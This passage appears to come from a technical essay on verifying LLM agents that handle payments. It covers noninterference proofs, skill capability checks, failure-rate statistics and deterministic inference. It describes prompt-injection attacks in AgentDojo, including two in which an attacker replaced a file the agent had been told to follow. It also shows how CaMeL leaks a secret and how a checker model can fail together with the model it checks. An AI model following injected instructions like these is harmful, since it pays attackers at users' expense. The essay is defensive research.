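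The theorem covers only the recorded state. Software outside the proof has to record external facts correctly, and the meta-agent will enforce an invariant even if it is badly written. A person who resolves a referred case may also break an invariant, so the theorem extends to those decisions only if each of them preserves the invariant. A language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix. Sterling found errors in earlier versions of the proofs and considers the current versions correct. The main induction is short enough to check by hand.

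### Proving that untrusted text can't affect a payment

Some rules can't be written as invariants because they compare pairs of runs. Suppose the amount of a payment must not depend on an untrusted web page. This holds only if the payment would have been the same if the page had been different, and nobody can tell that from the state of a single run. Rules of this kind are called noninterference properties.

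Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove noninterference for every program in a small language called LLMbda. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus with operations for prompting a model, forking or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and the interpreter passes that label on to whatever the value influences. A payment tool can then refuse an amount with an untrusted label.

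Since model replies are random, the theorem compares probability distributions. If two inputs differ only in parts hidden from some observer, the distributions of results visible to that observer must agree, apart from differences that unfinished runs, including blocked ones, could explain. If 2% of runs on each input don't finish, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most two percentage points.

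The proofs are in Lean and are about the same interpreter that runs the agents. This gives much stronger assurance than a written proof, because a mistake in the interpreter's label tracking would have made the proof fail. The interpreter is a function that takes the model as an argument, again called an oracle, which in a live run sends each prompt to a real model over the network. Garby and colleagues also proved that the interpreter's results have the distribution given by the language's formal definition, assuming that the model's replies follow a fixed distribution for each conversation.

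CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection, also tracks labels, but Garby and colleagues found that it can leak a secret through an assignment that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a flag to true and resets it only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset doesn't run, and CaMeL leaves the flag labelled public even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

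With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, an LLMbda agent completed 75% of its runs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policy checks on. Across three models, the LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. LLMbda has an explicit operation called endorsement that marks untrusted data as trusted, and the agent's code had used it on the file's contents. The theorem allows this, so the attacker got paid without breaking any proved property. Removing endorsement blocks the attack but makes legitimate tasks of this kind impossible.

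The bank in these tests was a simulation written in LLMbda itself. A real payment processor would be outside the proof, and somebody would have to make sure that the model of the processor was accurate.

### Three layers for agent skills

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats a skill's written instructions and its scripts separately. Each skill declares a set of capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network, and the aim is to prove that it never uses any others. The method has three layers:

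- Static analysis computes an upper bound on what the scripts can do.
- A typed dispatcher accepts a tool call only if its capability is in the declared set. This covers whatever the model returns.
- A bounded search looks for a session in which something changes without a matching approved entry in the log.

A skill's author ships the check results as a signed bundle, and the runtime repeats the checks when it loads the skill. In Metere's worked example, the author declared that a skill contacts a website and reads files. The static analysis found that the skill's script also writes to a cache, so the author had to declare that too.

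The published software is simpler than the theory. It scans scripts with text patterns, checks capabilities while the agent runs, and searches by listing every case. It has 53 unit tests and doesn't use an SMT solver. The theorem about scripts requires an analysis that never misses an effect, which text patterns can't guarantee. Listing every case also quickly becomes impossible. The worked example uses an SMT solver to cover sessions of 100 calls, but with three capabilities a plain search would have to check 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Metere estimates that a search is feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight calls.

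The proofs are sketches, and the final theorem is slightly too strong. Metere defines containment so that even a refused request for an undeclared capability violates it. The dispatcher can refuse such a request but can't stop the model from making it, so the argument shows only that no undeclared capability takes effect, which is the weaker but useful result.

A riskier choice is to stop asking a person to approve irreversible calls that use declared capabilities, which the runtime does once a skill has passed verification. Like L3M's effect classes, capabilities don't distinguish between large and small charges, so a payment skill could pass every layer and then make the wrong payment without review. An operator who drops the approval needs a separate check on amounts.

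### Probabilistic guarantees

How often an agent succeeds, or makes a permitted mistake, is a statistical question. One way to answer it is to learn a Markov model from recorded runs. The model is a set of states with a probability for each step between them, and it assumes that the next step depends only on the current state.

Suppose that after looking up an invoice, an agent charges the right amount 90% of the time, charges the wrong amount 1% of the time, and otherwise asks the user a question and looks up the invoice again. The probability x of eventually charging the wrong amount satisfies

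x = 0.01 + 0.09x

which gives x ≈ 1.1%. A probabilistic model checker solves equations like this for much larger models.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the 1% comes from 10 mistakes in 1,000 lookups, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The Markov assumption is also doubtful, since a language model's output depends on the whole conversation and the model may behave differently after its third question than after its first. Metere decided against this approach partly because vendors of closed models don't reveal the probabilities it needs.

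A simpler method is to count failures. By the same arithmetic as for conformance suites, 300 independent runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For a payment agent that handles 10,000 charges a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

Small failure rates also add up over a long run. If each call succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, then 50 calls in a row all succeed with probability

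0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Even if failures aren't independent, the chance that all 50 calls succeed is at least 95%, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual failure rates, 50 × 0.1% = 5%. However, this bound requires the 0.1% failure rate to hold for calls as they occur in real runs. An agent that has misread a currency at the start will get later calls wrong far more often than a test of isolated calls suggests.

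Dependence between runs weakens the 300-run bound more. If the 300 runs are 30 repetitions of ten tasks, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, they amount to ten independent runs and the bound rises to 26%. Garby and colleagues allow for this dependence. With one model, their agent resisted the more difficult attacks in all 141 runs, but these were three repetitions of 47 cases, so they report a 95% interval of 92.4% to 100% for the resistance rate. Treating the runs as independent would have raised the lower end to about 97%.

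Attackers break the assumption that requests are sampled at random, because one who finds a single wording that works can use it every time. A new model version or a rewritten tool description also makes old test results less relevant. None of this affects an invariant that fixed code enforces.

### Repeatable output

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt even when developers turn off random sampling. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, attribute this partly to numerical effects and to the way servers group requests into batches. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add in a different order for a larger batch, and the tiny difference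 can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher, after which the rest of the reply can diverge.

Engineers can prevent this with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Mandl and colleagues also cite two systems, LLM-42 and CoRun, that use verification or padding to reduce variation from batches and kernels.

Deterministic inference makes a run repeatable, which helps developers reproduce faults, but it doesn't make the run correct. If a model misreads 50 dollars as 5,000, it will do so every time it gets the same prompt, so running that prompt 300 times provides only one test. If a tool has a small, fixed set of possible prompts, a developer can test each one once and know all the replies in advance. Developers can't test every possible open-ended request, and changing one word of a prompt can change the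 reply.

For most purposes, two runs can differ in their text. Mandl and colleagues call two results equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use. For `create_charge`, those might be the operation, customer, amount and currency, but not the wording of a memo. They also describe a study in which checking each plan against a schema before any tool ran made most of the tested configurations fully reproducible. Other controls, such as forcing the choice of tool, had mixed effects on their own.

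### Tools with a model inside

Some handlers call a language model, for example to read the amount from a scanned invoice. Sterling's theorem applies unchanged to such a tool because the tool's replies are part of the oracle trace. In a proof about all outputs, the tool may return anything, just like the agent's own model.

This limits what the tool's contract can contain. A `read_invoice` tool can guarantee that it returns a positive integer, because code can check that, but not that the integer is the amount on the page. If the tool returns 500000 for Ana's invoice, the approval limit still blocks the charge, provided the user set that limit. If the host instead asks the user to approve 5,000 dollars and the user clicks "approve" without opening the invoice, the invariant holds but Ana pays 5,000 dollars.

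Some answers are easier to check than to find. Suppose a tool that uses a language model has to find the invoices covered by a bank payment of 180 dollars. It proposes three, for 50, 60 and 70 dollars. Ordinary code can confirm that these invoices exist, are unpaid and add up to 180 dollars, but it can't rule out that the customer meant to pay a different set with the same total.

When no such check exists, developers can at least restrict the possible replies. Garby and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts an untrusted email into one of a few fixed categories. An attacker who controls the email may be able to choose the category but can't insert any text, so with four categories the attacker controls at most two bits.

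The code has to treat unexpected replies as failures. STORM, a research agent in Weng and colleagues' study, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. It rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval.

Adding a second model as a checker may reduce harmful calls by less than you would expect from multiplying the two error rates. If the first model makes a harmful call 1% of the time and the second misses 1% of harmful calls, independent failures would give a combined rate of one in 10,000. But if both models read the same injected instruction, they may fail together, and that rate could be as high as 1%.
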